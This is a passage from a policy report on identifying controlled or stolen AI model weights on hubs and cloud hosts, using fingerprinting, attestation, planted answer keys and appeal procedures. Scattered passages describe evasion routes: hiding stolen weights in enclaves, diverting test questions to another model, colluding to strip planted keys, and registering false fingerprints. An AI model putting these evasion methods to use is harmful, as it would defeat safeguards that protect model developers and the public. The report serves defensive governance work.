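But most of the failures on Hugging Face involved models that someone had already found or whose uploaders openly advertised their purpose. The company could ban repeat uploaders, exchange hashes with Civitai and Ollama, and publish examples of what its rule on cyberattack models prohibits.

It would also need reviewers to apply the rules, though perhaps not many. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards would take about 1,600 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. At five minutes each, the 35,000 deepfake variants would take about 2,900 hours. Appeals and new uploads would add to that, but Hugging Face could probably afford a few more reviewers.

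Adding a fingerprint scanner to Hugging Face would be fairly easy. On its *Third-party scanner* page about Protect AI, Hugging Face invites other organisations to provide scanning information, so an authority with a list of controlled models could ask to join. But the present system would catch a leaked model too late, because a file can appear on the hub before it has been scanned, and someone may be able to copy it within minutes. The hub would have to keep new weights private until the fingerprint check had finished, which would briefly delay publication for everyone who uploads a model.

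## What can a cloud provider or inference host see of the models it runs?

A host that chooses its own models can inspect them fully, and a service that imports customers' weights could check them on arrival. A company that rents out whole machines may be unable to see what its customers run, because providers such as Amazon have removed their own access. Outsiders can test a model by examining its answers, but these tests either wrongly match many unlisted models to listed ones or need the developer to prepare the model before release. American rules mostly focus on identifying cloud companies' customers.

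Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells all three kinds of service, and it can see far more in some than in others.

### Hosts that choose their own models

A host with a fixed catalogue downloads the weights itself and advertises the model by name. It can hash the files or fingerprint the weights before offering the model to customers. Those customers supply prompts, not weights, so checking the weights would not break a promise to keep customer data private.

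Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counts at least 16 inference providers headquartered outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including AWS through its Bedrock service. The American hosts Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models on American chips. The count doesn't measure traffic, so some of the 16 may have few users. But if the United States restricted that model, an order to those 16 companies would cut off much of the supply outside China, and the government could find them without fingerprinting the model.

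Many of these hosts rent the machines they use. As Bresnick describes, American-owned data centres rent capacity to inference providers, which sell access to the models. The inference provider knows which model it is serving, but the data centre's owner may not, so a screening law should put the duty to check on the inference provider.

A fingerprint would be more useful when a host is careless or dishonest. The host might buy a fine-tuned model from a start-up without asking which base model the start-up used, or sell a controlled model under another name.

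### Services that import a customer's weights

Bedrock also lets customers bring their own models. The customer puts the files in Amazon's storage and starts an import job, which AWS says takes several minutes. The job detects the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged) and checks that Bedrock can run it.

Knowing a model's architecture is not enough to identify it, since many developers build models to the same design. AWS accepts fine-tunes, models with changed vocabularies and models that customers trained from scratch. But its software already has to open the files to import a model, so it could fingerprint the model at the same time. Fingerprinting with modelDNA takes two minutes, which would not add much to an import that already takes several.

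Amazon would first have to consider its promises to customers. AWS commits in its contracts to prevent staff from accessing customer data for unauthorised purposes, and says it never needs to access or copy that data without the customer's knowledge and authorisation. An automatic check seems compatible with these promises if the customer agrees to it before importing anything. No employee would have to see the weights unless the check found a match, and even then a reviewer could start with the scores.

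### Rented machines

A customer who wants more control can rent a machine from Amazon's EC2 service and install any software and models. These machines run on the Nitro System, Amazon's own hardware and low-level software. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to the underlying host, read the memory of a customer's machine or access data on its encrypted disks. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data.

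The restriction also covers AI chips, and it is in the contract as well as the hardware. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS specifically wanted to be unable to access customers' model weights. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* quotes the service terms, in which AWS promises that Amazon's staff have no technical means of reading customer content on Nitro machines.

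NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine these claims, according to AWS. Amazon commissioned the review, and a sound design can still contain a bug. Even so, the review makes it more likely that Amazon cannot look, rather than just promising not to.

Amazon knows who pays for each machine, which chips it has and how long it runs. It might guess from this that a customer with eight graphics cards is running a large language model, but not which one. Scanning stored files would not reliably identify the model either, because a customer can encrypt the weights before uploading them and decrypt them only on the rented machine.

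A government could order Amazon to scan these machines anyway, but Amazon would first have to build a way to access them. That access would weaken the protection for every other customer, including AI developers who rent machines and worry about theft. Asking the customer to prove what is running would probably be better.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it. Confidential computing also protects the file during use. The processor keeps memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected area, often called an enclave, which the machine's owner cannot read. AWS uses the term "confidential computing" more broadly, to include the lack of operator access in its Nitro system.

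Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional controlled model, wants a hospital to run it on a cloud company's machines without the hospital or the cloud company being able to copy it. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the cloud. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware, a process called attestation. The developer checks the signature and the hash, and releases the decryption key only if the enclave is running the expected software. A cloud employee who copied the disk or the memory would get only encrypted data.

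The same approach can protect valuable weights from theft by the developer's own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that shut out even the customer's administrators.

But someone who stole Heron could also use confidential computing. They could encrypt the model, upload it and decrypt it only inside an enclave, where the cloud company could not read it. The enclave would protect the stolen copy as well as it protects a lawful owner's, because the chip checks what software is running but doesn't check who owns the model. Banning confidential computing would therefore make stolen copies easier to find, but it would also expose controlled models to theft.

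### Proving which model is running without showing it

A host could also learn something about the model from attestation. Attestation usually measures only the software present when the enclave starts, though, and the weights load later from a disk. Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI hosting, explains in *Model weights* how it adds the weights to the attestation.

Tinfoil packs a specific version of a model into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes the hashes until one code, the root hash, represents the whole image. The enclave's configuration contains that root hash, so the chip's signature covers it. Each time the software reads from the disk, the enclave checks the data against the root hash, so nobody can swap in different weights later. Anyone with the original files can rebuild the image and confirm that the root hash is the same.

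This proves a model's identity without revealing its weights. Heron's developer could give an authority Heron's root hash, and the authority could then recognise Heron in an enclave without holding a copy of the model. The method also works well for a list of approved models. For example, a cloud company could allow only enclaves whose root hash belongs to a known public model.

It works less well for a list of banned models, because the root hash is an exact hash and a fine-tuned Heron would not match it. An authority that saw an unfamiliar root hash could not tell whether it came from a Heron derivative or a private model that a bank had trained.

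One possible solution is to run a fingerprinting program inside the enclave. The program would read the weights, compare them with the reference list and tell the host only whether they matched. The chip would sign this report together with the root hash. modelDNA's fingerprints are small enough for this, but the enclave would also have to prove that it was not running other weights hidden in its software.

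Zero-knowledge proofs also let someone prove a statement about secret data, and they don't rely on a chip maker. For models with billions of weights, these proofs have so far needed far more computing than running the model, so signed reports from enclaves look more practical.

### Comparing a model's answers

An authority that cannot inspect a host's machines can still question the model as a customer. But a language model generates its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DistDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's answers slightly more than switching to another model in the same family did.

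Their method, DistDNA, therefore compares whole ranges of answers. It asks 20 questions four times each, and a separate program turns each of the 80 answers into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Then it compares the two models on each question using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

*discrepancy = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B*

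If both models answer in the same way, answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and the result is close to zero. The similarity of two answers is e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. It is 1 for identical answers and falls towards 0 as d grows.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with answers of two numbers each. Half of model A's answers are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0). Half of model B's are (0, 1) and half are (0, −1). Both models' answers average (0, 0), so comparing averages would show no difference.

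With σ set to 1, two answers from A are equally likely to be identical, which gives a similarity of 1, or two units apart, which gives 0.135. The average similarity is 0.568 for A, and the same for B. An answer from A is always √2 units away from an answer from B, which gives a similarity of 0.368. The discrepancy is 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.400, so the method can distinguish the models.

DistDNA builds a reference list by collecting 640 answers from each listed model at eight settings. It matches an unknown model to the nearest reference. In a test with 115 models and 36 combinations of settings, it identified the right model 81.3% of the time, or 89.9% with a trained classifier. Random guessing would have been right 0.9% of the time.

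DistDNA also worked on commercial services. It correctly identified 97.6% of queries to 106 services, and 86.8% in a separate test of 86 services that included many closely related versions. Answers in the first test were limited to 128 tokens, so a full set of 80 came to at most about 10,000 tokens. That would cost about ten cents even at $10 per million tokens.

Repeating questions helps more than adding new ones. In a smaller test with 30 models and the classifier, asking 80 different questions once each gave 92.4% accuracy, while asking five questions 16 times each gave 99.8%. Asking the same five questions only four times each gave about 82%.

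In all these tests, however, the model being identified was always on the list. Most models in a host's catalogue would not be. Hu and colleagues tested how the method handles unlisted models, using a separate set of 30 models and leaving six off the list at a time. They added a filter that could label a model "unknown", and set it to accept a chosen share of the listed models.

| Share of listed models the filter aimed to accept | Unlisted models matched to a listed one | Listed models rejected as unknown |
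|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.2% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 15.5% |

Even the strictest setting wrongly matched almost one in five unlisted models. With distance alone and no filter, the error rate at the 95% setting was 83.5%. These rates could differ for a short list of unusually capable models, since the tested models were mostly small and many were close relatives. For now, DistDNA seems much better at checking whether a service runs the model it advertises than at finding hidden copies of a controlled model.

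Hu and colleagues warn that similar answers do not prove that anyone copied weights. A model distilled from Heron might answer much as Heron does without containing any of its weights. The researchers call for documents or evidence from the weights before anyone acts on a serious accusation, and for a way to contest the accusation. The method can also miss real derivatives, because it is designed to identify one exact model. For example, it treats Qwen2.5-0.5B and the version its developers fine-tuned to follow instructions as different models, so it might not match a thief's fine-tune of Heron to Heron.

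A host that recognised the test questions could also send them to a different model. The authority could make this harder by keeping its questions secret and changing them regularly. DistDNA does not require a particular set of questions, as long as both models get the same ones.

### Planting secret answers

Before releasing a model, a developer can make it easier to recognise by training it to give unusual answers to certain questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is the official language of Germany?" A model would normally answer "German", but the marked model answers "Deutsch".

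The answer has to be unusual enough to be good evidence but sensible enough that learning it does not damage the model. Nasery and colleagues rank the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three. On average, the original model would have given the chosen answer 1.4% of the time. During training, they mix in ordinary text from the original model and repeatedly pull the weights back towards their original values.

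Researchers planted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs, called keys, in a Llama model with eight billion weights, with little loss of performance. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred before the model became noticeably worse. The new keys also survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions better than earlier kinds did.

The chance of a false match falls quickly as the tester asks more questions. If the tester asks M questions, requires at least m of the secret answers and chose each answer from k candidates, the false positive rate is at most

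*exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²]*

With three candidates, an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of giving each secret answer, so it would give at most 6.7 of 20 on average. The chance that it gives all 20 is at most about one in 53 million. If the tester accepts 15 out of 20, perhaps because a thief's fine-tuning has erased some keys, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most about one in 1,000. These figures assume that the developer chose the answers at random and kept them secret.

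This is far stronger evidence of copying than DistDNA provides, and 20 one-word answers cost almost nothing. But the host sees each question and may block it in future, so Nasery and colleagues advise assuming that a key is useless after one test. At 20 keys per test, 24,576 keys would be enough for about 1,200 tests, which seems plenty for checking a list of hosts, but not for checking each of them daily.

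A developer could also plant different keys in each customer's copy, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the customer. Customers could collude by comparing their copies and avoiding the answers that differed, but Nasery and colleagues found that planting more keys helps to defeat this.

The main disadvantage is that the developer has to plant the keys before the model is released or stolen. Nobody can add them to copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded, and a thief might steal a version of Heron that predates the keys. Planted keys would work best for a closed model whose developer expects a government to control it.

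### Rules about customers

Governments have shown more interest in who rents computing power than in which models customers run. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal stemmed from a January 2021 executive order and never took effect.

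The reporting duty would have revealed little about stolen models because it covered training. Training a large model can take thousands of chips, but a thief needs only enough to run the finished model. The identity checks could have been more useful, because investigators who found a stolen model by other means could have used them to get a name.

The AI Diffusion Rule's warning sign for cloud companies also relied on questioning customers. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains the underlying concern that a company that helped a customer train a controlled model might be aiding and abetting an export violation. The rule suggested no way to check the customer's answers against the weights.

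In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. According to Pillsbury, one condition concerned the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers and keeping unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights also introduced a control on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and export law had generally allowed this. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions.

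The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers chips a data centre already has if it later starts using them for such a customer. Data centres that were already serving these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

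The rule therefore requires suppliers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect ownership, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS (2026) had already applied a similar headquarters test in May, when its guidance told exporters to keep applying for licences for chips meant for companies based in or owned from these countries.

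The licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on the model's origin, so no one has to find out which model a customer runs. A data centre could need a licence to serve a Chinese weather service, but it would not need one to serve a Canadian company running a stolen copy of Heron on the same machines. An American host also does not trigger the requirement merely by offering DeepSeek's model.

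The size threshold makes the rule even less suited to finding stolen models. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, and BIS adds together data centres that work as a unit. This threshold is a reasonable starting point for finding companies that train large models. But a single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with 400 billion weights at one byte each. Serving Heron from one such machine would use about 1% of the threshold.

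## How many models would be flagged wrongly, and how should those cases be handled?

A fingerprint test that correctly clears 99% of unrelated models would still wrongly flag about 32,700 models on Hugging Face. For nine in ten matches to be right, the test could wrongly flag only one unrelated model in 100,000, and no published evaluation is large enough to show that any tool is that accurate. A match can also mislead when the measurement is correct, for example when two models were built on the same public base. A hub would therefore need reviewers and an appeals process as well as a good fingerprint.

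### False matches among 3.27 million models

Suppose 300 of the 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face descend from a controlled model, and a test finds 95% of them, or 285. The number of lawful models the test flags depends on its false positive rate, the share of unrelated models it flags as derivatives. Precision is the share of flagged models that are derivatives.

| False positive rate | Lawful models flagged | Derivatives found | Precision |
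|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 32,700 | 285 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 3,270 | 285 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 330 | 285 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 33 | 285 | 90% |

Precision is so low in the first two rows because unrelated models outnumber derivatives by almost 11,000 to one. At that ratio, false matches outnumber true ones even though the screen catches most derivatives and wrongly flags only a small share of unrelated models.

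The same thing would happen with a real test that did very well in a trial. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena had earlier developed a method that compares models' outputs, and Li and colleagues tried it on 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It found 146 of the related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair, so over 99% of its matches were right. With the same error rates on the hub, it would find about 274 of the 300 derivatives and wrongly flag about 1,360 other models, so only 17% of its matches would be right.

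A score that looks like a probability can mislead reviewers in the same way. If modelDNA gives an upload a 0.97 probability of descending from Heron, the fictional controlled model, that does not mean 97% of such matches on a hub would be correct. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted these probabilities to artificial pairs of models, and they advise trusting the tool's rankings and verdicts more than the exact values.

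The figure of 300 derivatives is an assumption. With 3,000, precision at a 1% false positive rate would rise to 8%. If a closed model had just leaked, the hub might hold only a handful of its derivatives, and then even a very accurate test would produce mostly false matches.

Reviewers would have the most work when the hub first scanned its existing models. At an hour per match, 20 people would need about a year to review 32,700 false matches, while one person could review 33 in a week. After that, the hub would mainly need to check new uploads. If it gained 4,000 models a day, a 1% false positive rate would produce 40 false matches a day, and a 0.001% rate would produce about 15 a year.

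A longer reference list adds to the total because each upload has more chances to match something by accident. If the chance of a false match with one entry is *e*, the chance of at least one false match on a list of *K* entries is

*1 − (1 − e)^K*

For small error rates, this is close to *K* times *e*. With an error rate of 0.001% per entry, screening against a list of 100 models would wrongly flag about 3,270 models, and a list of 1,000 would raise that to about 32,600. The formula assumes that accidental matches are independent, so it probably overstates the number of wrongly flagged models when a list has many similar entries. An upload that wrongly matches one version of Qwen may well match the next version too, but it is still only one model to review.

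Precision doesn't have to fall as the list grows. If every new entry had 300 derivatives of its own, real matches would increase along with false ones. But adding entries that hardly anyone has copied would give reviewers more work and turn up few real matches.

### What published tests can establish

A tool that makes no mistakes in a small test may still have a fairly high error rate. If it wrongly matches a share *p* of unrelated pairs, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A clean result on *n* pairs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*n*.

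Zeng and colleagues tested AWM, which compares attention weights, on 90 unrelated pairs and found no false matches. By the 3/*n* rule, where *n* is the number of pairs tested, its error rate could still be as high as 3.3%. The table applies the same reasoning to other tests. Li and colleagues' trial had one error, which raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

| Test | Unrelated pairs | False matches | Upper limit on error rate | False flags on the hub at that limit |
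|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's kit | 56 | 0 | 5.4% | 175,000 |
| AWM (Zeng and colleagues) | 90 | 0 | 3.3% | 109,000 |
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | 107 | 0 | 2.8% | 92,000 |
| Output comparison (Li and colleagues) | 2,400 | 1 | 0.2% | 6,500 |

The last two columns give upper limits on errors rather than estimates, so the tools may be far better than these figures suggest. However, the limits are a little too low because the pairs were not independent. Zeng and colleagues made their 90 pairs from only 20 models, so one unusual model would have affected nine pairs. At most ten pairs could be chosen without using any model twice, and ten results without an error rule out only error rates above 26%.

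AWM was tested on only 90 unrelated pairs, but their scores averaged about 0.4 on its 100-point scale and none exceeded 1.5, so a threshold of 5 looks safe. Concluding that the error rate is as low as one in 100,000, though, requires a guess about how often extreme scores occur. Zeng and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.28, which puts the highest score four standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, one that high would appear in only about three of every 1,000 sets of 90 pairs, so extreme scores are probably more common than a bell curve would suggest.

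Researchers usually accept a much higher false positive rate than a hub could. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another method for tracing models, reports how many derivatives it finds at a false positive rate of 1%, because false claims can have serious legal and reputational consequences. Zeng and colleagues also report results at 1%, which is about 1,000 times the rate a hub would need.

A test on 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false positives would show a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but showing a rate below 0.001% would take 300,000 pairs. The largest collections of suspect models in this research are far smaller. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) used about 700 suspect models and reported almost no false positives. Even with no false positives at all, a test on 700 independent pairs would only rule out rates above 0.4%.

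A hub could run a test with 300,000 pairs by picking 300,000 of its models at random and comparing each one with a listed model. At two minutes per fingerprint, a hundred computers would finish in about four days. Reviewers would only have to investigate the matches, so nobody would need to know the ancestry of all 300,000 beforehand. If the hub held 300 derivatives, about 27 would be in the sample.

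The tool would need an error rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were exactly one in 100,000, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 pairs without a mistake. At one in a million, the chance would be 74%.

A statistical guarantee could reduce the need for such large tests. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing fingerprinting methods for relying on rules of thumb without a rigorous guarantee. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) shows how to calculate one for a single pair of models. The tester makes altered copies of one model that training could just as easily have produced, for example by shuffling interchangeable units inside a layer, and compares each copy with the other model. With 99,999 copies, if the two models were trained independently, there is at most a one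 in 100,000 chance that the original will be more similar to the other model than all the copies are.

This method correctly identified every related pair among 21 models. But its guarantee depends on assumptions about how developers built and trained the models, and the version designed to withstand tampering has no exact guarantee. The method would also flag two separate fine-tunes of the same base as related, because their training was not independent.

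### Models with a shared public ancestor

Matches between models that share an ancestor could easily outnumber accidental matches. Suppose Heron's developer built it from Osprey, a fictional open model, and that 5,000 other models on the hub also come from Osprey. A fingerprint that detects Osprey's weights would match all 5,000 to Heron. Even with a false positive rate of 0.001% for unrelated models, the test's precision would fall from 90% to about 5%.

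Published error rates usually leave these cases out. Bin Adil and Aamir did not count a Mistral-7B fine-tune's match with the wrong version of Mistral-7B as a mistake, because the models are related. That is reasonable for a tool that traces model families. But if a law restricts Heron and its derivatives, a match between Heron and any of Osprey's other descendants is still a false match.

Developers sometimes build valuable closed models on public ones. Cursor, for example, based Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports a Cursor executive's estimate that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. If a government restricted Composer 2, a careless hub might flag every Kimi K2.5 derivative, including some made before Composer 2 existed.

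Comparing models' answers can also mistake one relative for another. *TokenPrint* (2026) tried to identify the base of each of five models that DeepSeek had made by training open models on its R1 model's answers. In four cases, a relative ranked above the true base. In one of these, the true base, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 0.57, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.58.

Comparing each match with Osprey as well as Heron would help, but many mistakes would remain. If a hub could tell descendants from siblings with the 82.4% accuracy that Li and colleagues reached, and made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would keep about 235 of the 285 real derivatives and wrongly keep about 880 of the 5,000 cousins. Precision would rise only to about 20%. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) does better at rejecting false claims of descent.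 On the Llama 3 family, its method would score a true claim higher than a false one 97.7% of the time. That would help a reviewer, but it is far from accurate enough to block models automatically.

An authority could avoid much of this trouble by running each new entry's fingerprint against a large sample of existing models before using it. A newly leaked closed model should match very few. If thousands match, the entry probably contains weights from a public model, and the authority should identify that model before any hub starts blocking uploads.

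### The Upstage dispute

A public accusation in South Korea shows the risk of relying on one measurement. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, head of Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the models' normalisation layers.

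Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a briefing the next day for about 70 people, with about 2,000 more watching online. Digital Today reports that Kim disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and called the similarity a statistical illusion. The dispute ended within days. *solar vs glm*, an analysis from Sionic AI itself, concluded that normalisation layers alone are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another.

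Two lists of numbers can appear similar mostly because all their values are close to 1. For example, (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But subtracting each list's average leaves (0, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.1, 0), which have a similarity of −0.5.

Upstage could answer quickly because it had good records and its chief executive could attract public attention. A student who fine-tuned Osprey on a rented machine may have deleted everything except the final model. An appeals process that accepted only full training logs would therefore be unfair to the people least able to defend themselves.

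### Correct matches of licensed models

Sometimes a model descends from a listed one, but its maker has permission. When users noticed that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, raised concerns about the Kimi licence. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*, the licence requires companies with monthly revenue above $20 million to credit Kimi prominently, which Composer 2 did not do. Moonshot later said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor was using the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

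Everyone eventually agreed on where the weights came from, so a more accurate fingerprint would not have settled whether their use was permitted. Moonshot's initial concern also suggests that a developer's first reaction does not reliably show who has permission. Before treating a correct match as a violation, a hub should ask for the licence records and give the uploader a chance to produce a contract.

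### False registrations

Someone could also abuse the list by registering a fingerprint designed to match other people's models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser could win claims against independent models under common tests of model ownership. The attack always succeeded against the kinds of tests studied, and it also worked against Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

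These tests compare models' answers to chosen inputs. A developer registers some test inputs with a trusted third party, which records the date. If a model registered later gives similar answers, the third party concludes that it is a copy. This works only if unrelated models would answer those inputs differently. Asking for the capital of France would prove nothing, because almost any good model would answer "Paris".

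In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a more sophisticated version of this trick on image classifiers, slightly altering photographs so that models would recognise them with unusually high confidence. In a test with photographs of dogs, this cut the measured distance between the attacker's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. The independent models then looked more like copies than the actual copies, which were 0.108 away on average.

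FIT-Print makes this harder by requiring the developer to choose a target in advance. In the main experiments, the target was a picture of a file and a pen made of 256 black or white squares. The developer alters 256 test images until the model's responses reproduce the picture, one square per image. In one version, the verifier compares the model's output for each altered image with its output for the original. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.924, the square is one colour, and otherwise it is the other.

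To check a suspect model, the verifier repeats the test and counts the wrong squares. An unrelated model that produced colours at random would get about 128 wrong. FIT-Print reports a match if no more than 80 are wrong. For a target with *k* squares and a limit of *t* mistakes, the chance that random colours pass is

*[C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, t)] / 2^k*

where *C(k, d)* is the number of ways to choose *d* squares out of *k*. With 256 squares and 80 mistakes, this is about one in a billion.

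FIT-Print recognised all 48 copied or modified models in the test and made no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five other methods that also relied on outputs had false-match rates of 4.0% to 39.6%. Shao and colleagues tried to cause false matches in FIT-Print by designing test images that would also work on independent models, but this hardly changed the number of wrong squares.

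The one-in-a-billion figure applies to random colours, not to a clever attacker, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge having no formal proof against false claims. There were no errors in the 144 comparisons, but the ordinary error rate could still be as high as about 2%. Most of the experiments used small image classifiers, though a short trial with the older language models GPT-2 and BERT also worked.

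FIT-Print also needs a trustworthy registry, which does not exist yet. Shao and colleagues suggest an intellectual property office or an AI regulator. In their design, the developer gives the registry the model, the images and the target. For a closed model, an inspector could instead watch the registration on the developer's machines, so the registry would never hold the weights.

A preset target does not stop someone from registering another developer's model. Anyone can download Osprey, prepare test images for it and claim to be its developer. The registration date would expose this only if Osprey's real developer had registered first. The authority should therefore ask for training records with each new entry, and refuse any entry that matches an older public model unless the applicant can explain the match.

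### From a match to a decision

No government has adopted a procedure for these cases, but the error rates suggest what a reasonable one would include.

1. The hub runs a cheap fingerprint test on every upload. This test can tolerate some false matches, because its main job is to rule out most models quickly.

2. The hub runs a stricter test that measures something different on the models that match. If the first test wrongly flags 32,700 models and the second wrongly accepts 0.1% of those, about 33 remain. If each test finds 95% of real derivatives, the two together find about 90%. With AWM as the second test, checking all the matches would take about 275 hours on one graphics card. This calculation assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, so it doesn't apply to Osprey's other descendants, which could fool both.

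3. A person reviews what is left. The reviewer looks for a shared base, checks the list of licensees and asks the uploader for an explanation. If the evidence is ambiguous, the reviewer should be able to say so. Hu and colleagues found that letting their output test decline to answer about half of the queries cut its errors on the rest to zero, in a trial where every model was on the list.

4. The hub temporarily blocks downloads of the weights but keeps the files, the description and the download history. If the match was wrong, it can then restore everything at once. Deleting the model could destroy a lawful developer's only copy, along with evidence that an investigator might need.

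5. The hub tells the uploader which listed model matched, what kinds of tests it used, which law applies and how to appeal. It should describe the result neutrally.

6. The uploader can appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. The authority then has a short deadline, perhaps five working days, to uphold the restriction with reasons. If it misses the deadline, the hub restores the model unless a court has ordered otherwise.

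7. A developer who knowingly registers a false fingerprint loses access to the list and pays the costs of the people it harmed. The authority also publishes how many matches and successful appeals each entry produces, so that outsiders can spot a bad one.

The notice has to disclose enough for an uploader to challenge a mistake without making the test easier to evade. Bin Adil and Aamir want anyone to be able to rerun a comparison, which would make such challenges much easier. For a published model such as Qwen, this reveals little because the weights are already public. For a closed model, exact scores could help a thief avoid detection. An independent expert could see those scores and rerun the tests on the uploader's behalf.

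Instead of a full training log, an uploader could offer a few saved checkpoints that show how the model moved away from Osprey during training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five base models three times in succession and recovered the correct order of the versions in all five cases. A reviewer might use the same method to check that a developer's checkpoints form a believable sequence, although nobody has tested it on faked checkpoints.

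### American and European rules on appeals

The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 already deal with mistaken removals. The American law lets an uploader send a counter-notice, which is also the last stage of a Content ID dispute. The European law covers illegal content more generally, as well as breaches of a platform's own rules.

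| | US copyright counter-notice | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The platform tells the uploader that it has removed the material | The platform gives the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and any use of automation |
| Time to object | No fixed deadline | At least six months |
| Who decides | The platform restores the material unless the claimant goes to court | The platform decides, with qualified staff supervising |
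| Time for a decision | 10 to 14 business days | No fixed number of days, but the platform must act promptly |
| Bad claims | A person who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages | The platform suspends people who often make plainly unfounded complaints |

The European rules are the better model for explaining and reviewing a match. They forbid a platform from deciding a complaint by automated means alone, so a hub could not just rerun the same fingerprint check. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision is not binding. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules. Separate provisions apply when a platform acts on a formal government order, but the user must still get reasons and information about how to challenge it.

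The American law is better at forcing a decision because a claimant who does nothing loses, so the platform doesn't have to work out who is right. A model list could use the same principle with a shorter wait. If a hub wrongly flagged 40 uploads a day and kept each one offline for two weeks, about 560 lawful models would be unavailable at any time. A two-day review would reduce that to about 80.

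The counter-notice would fit model screening badly. The uploader must give a name and address, which the platform passes to the claimant, and must accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. This could deter hobbyists who publish under pseudonyms, even when they have done nothing wrong. The law also requires uploaders to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they believe the removal was a mistake. Someone who merged a dozen models may be unable to declare this honestly because they may not know where all the weights came from.

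### What delay would cost

If a hub leaves a controlled model online during review, it cannot take back the copies that people download. Even an obscure malicious model on Hugging Face had 108 downloads in three days, and a newly leaked model from a leading laboratory would attract far more attention. Blocking a lawful model also causes harm. A start-up may miss a launch, and other people's software that downloads the model automatically may stop working.

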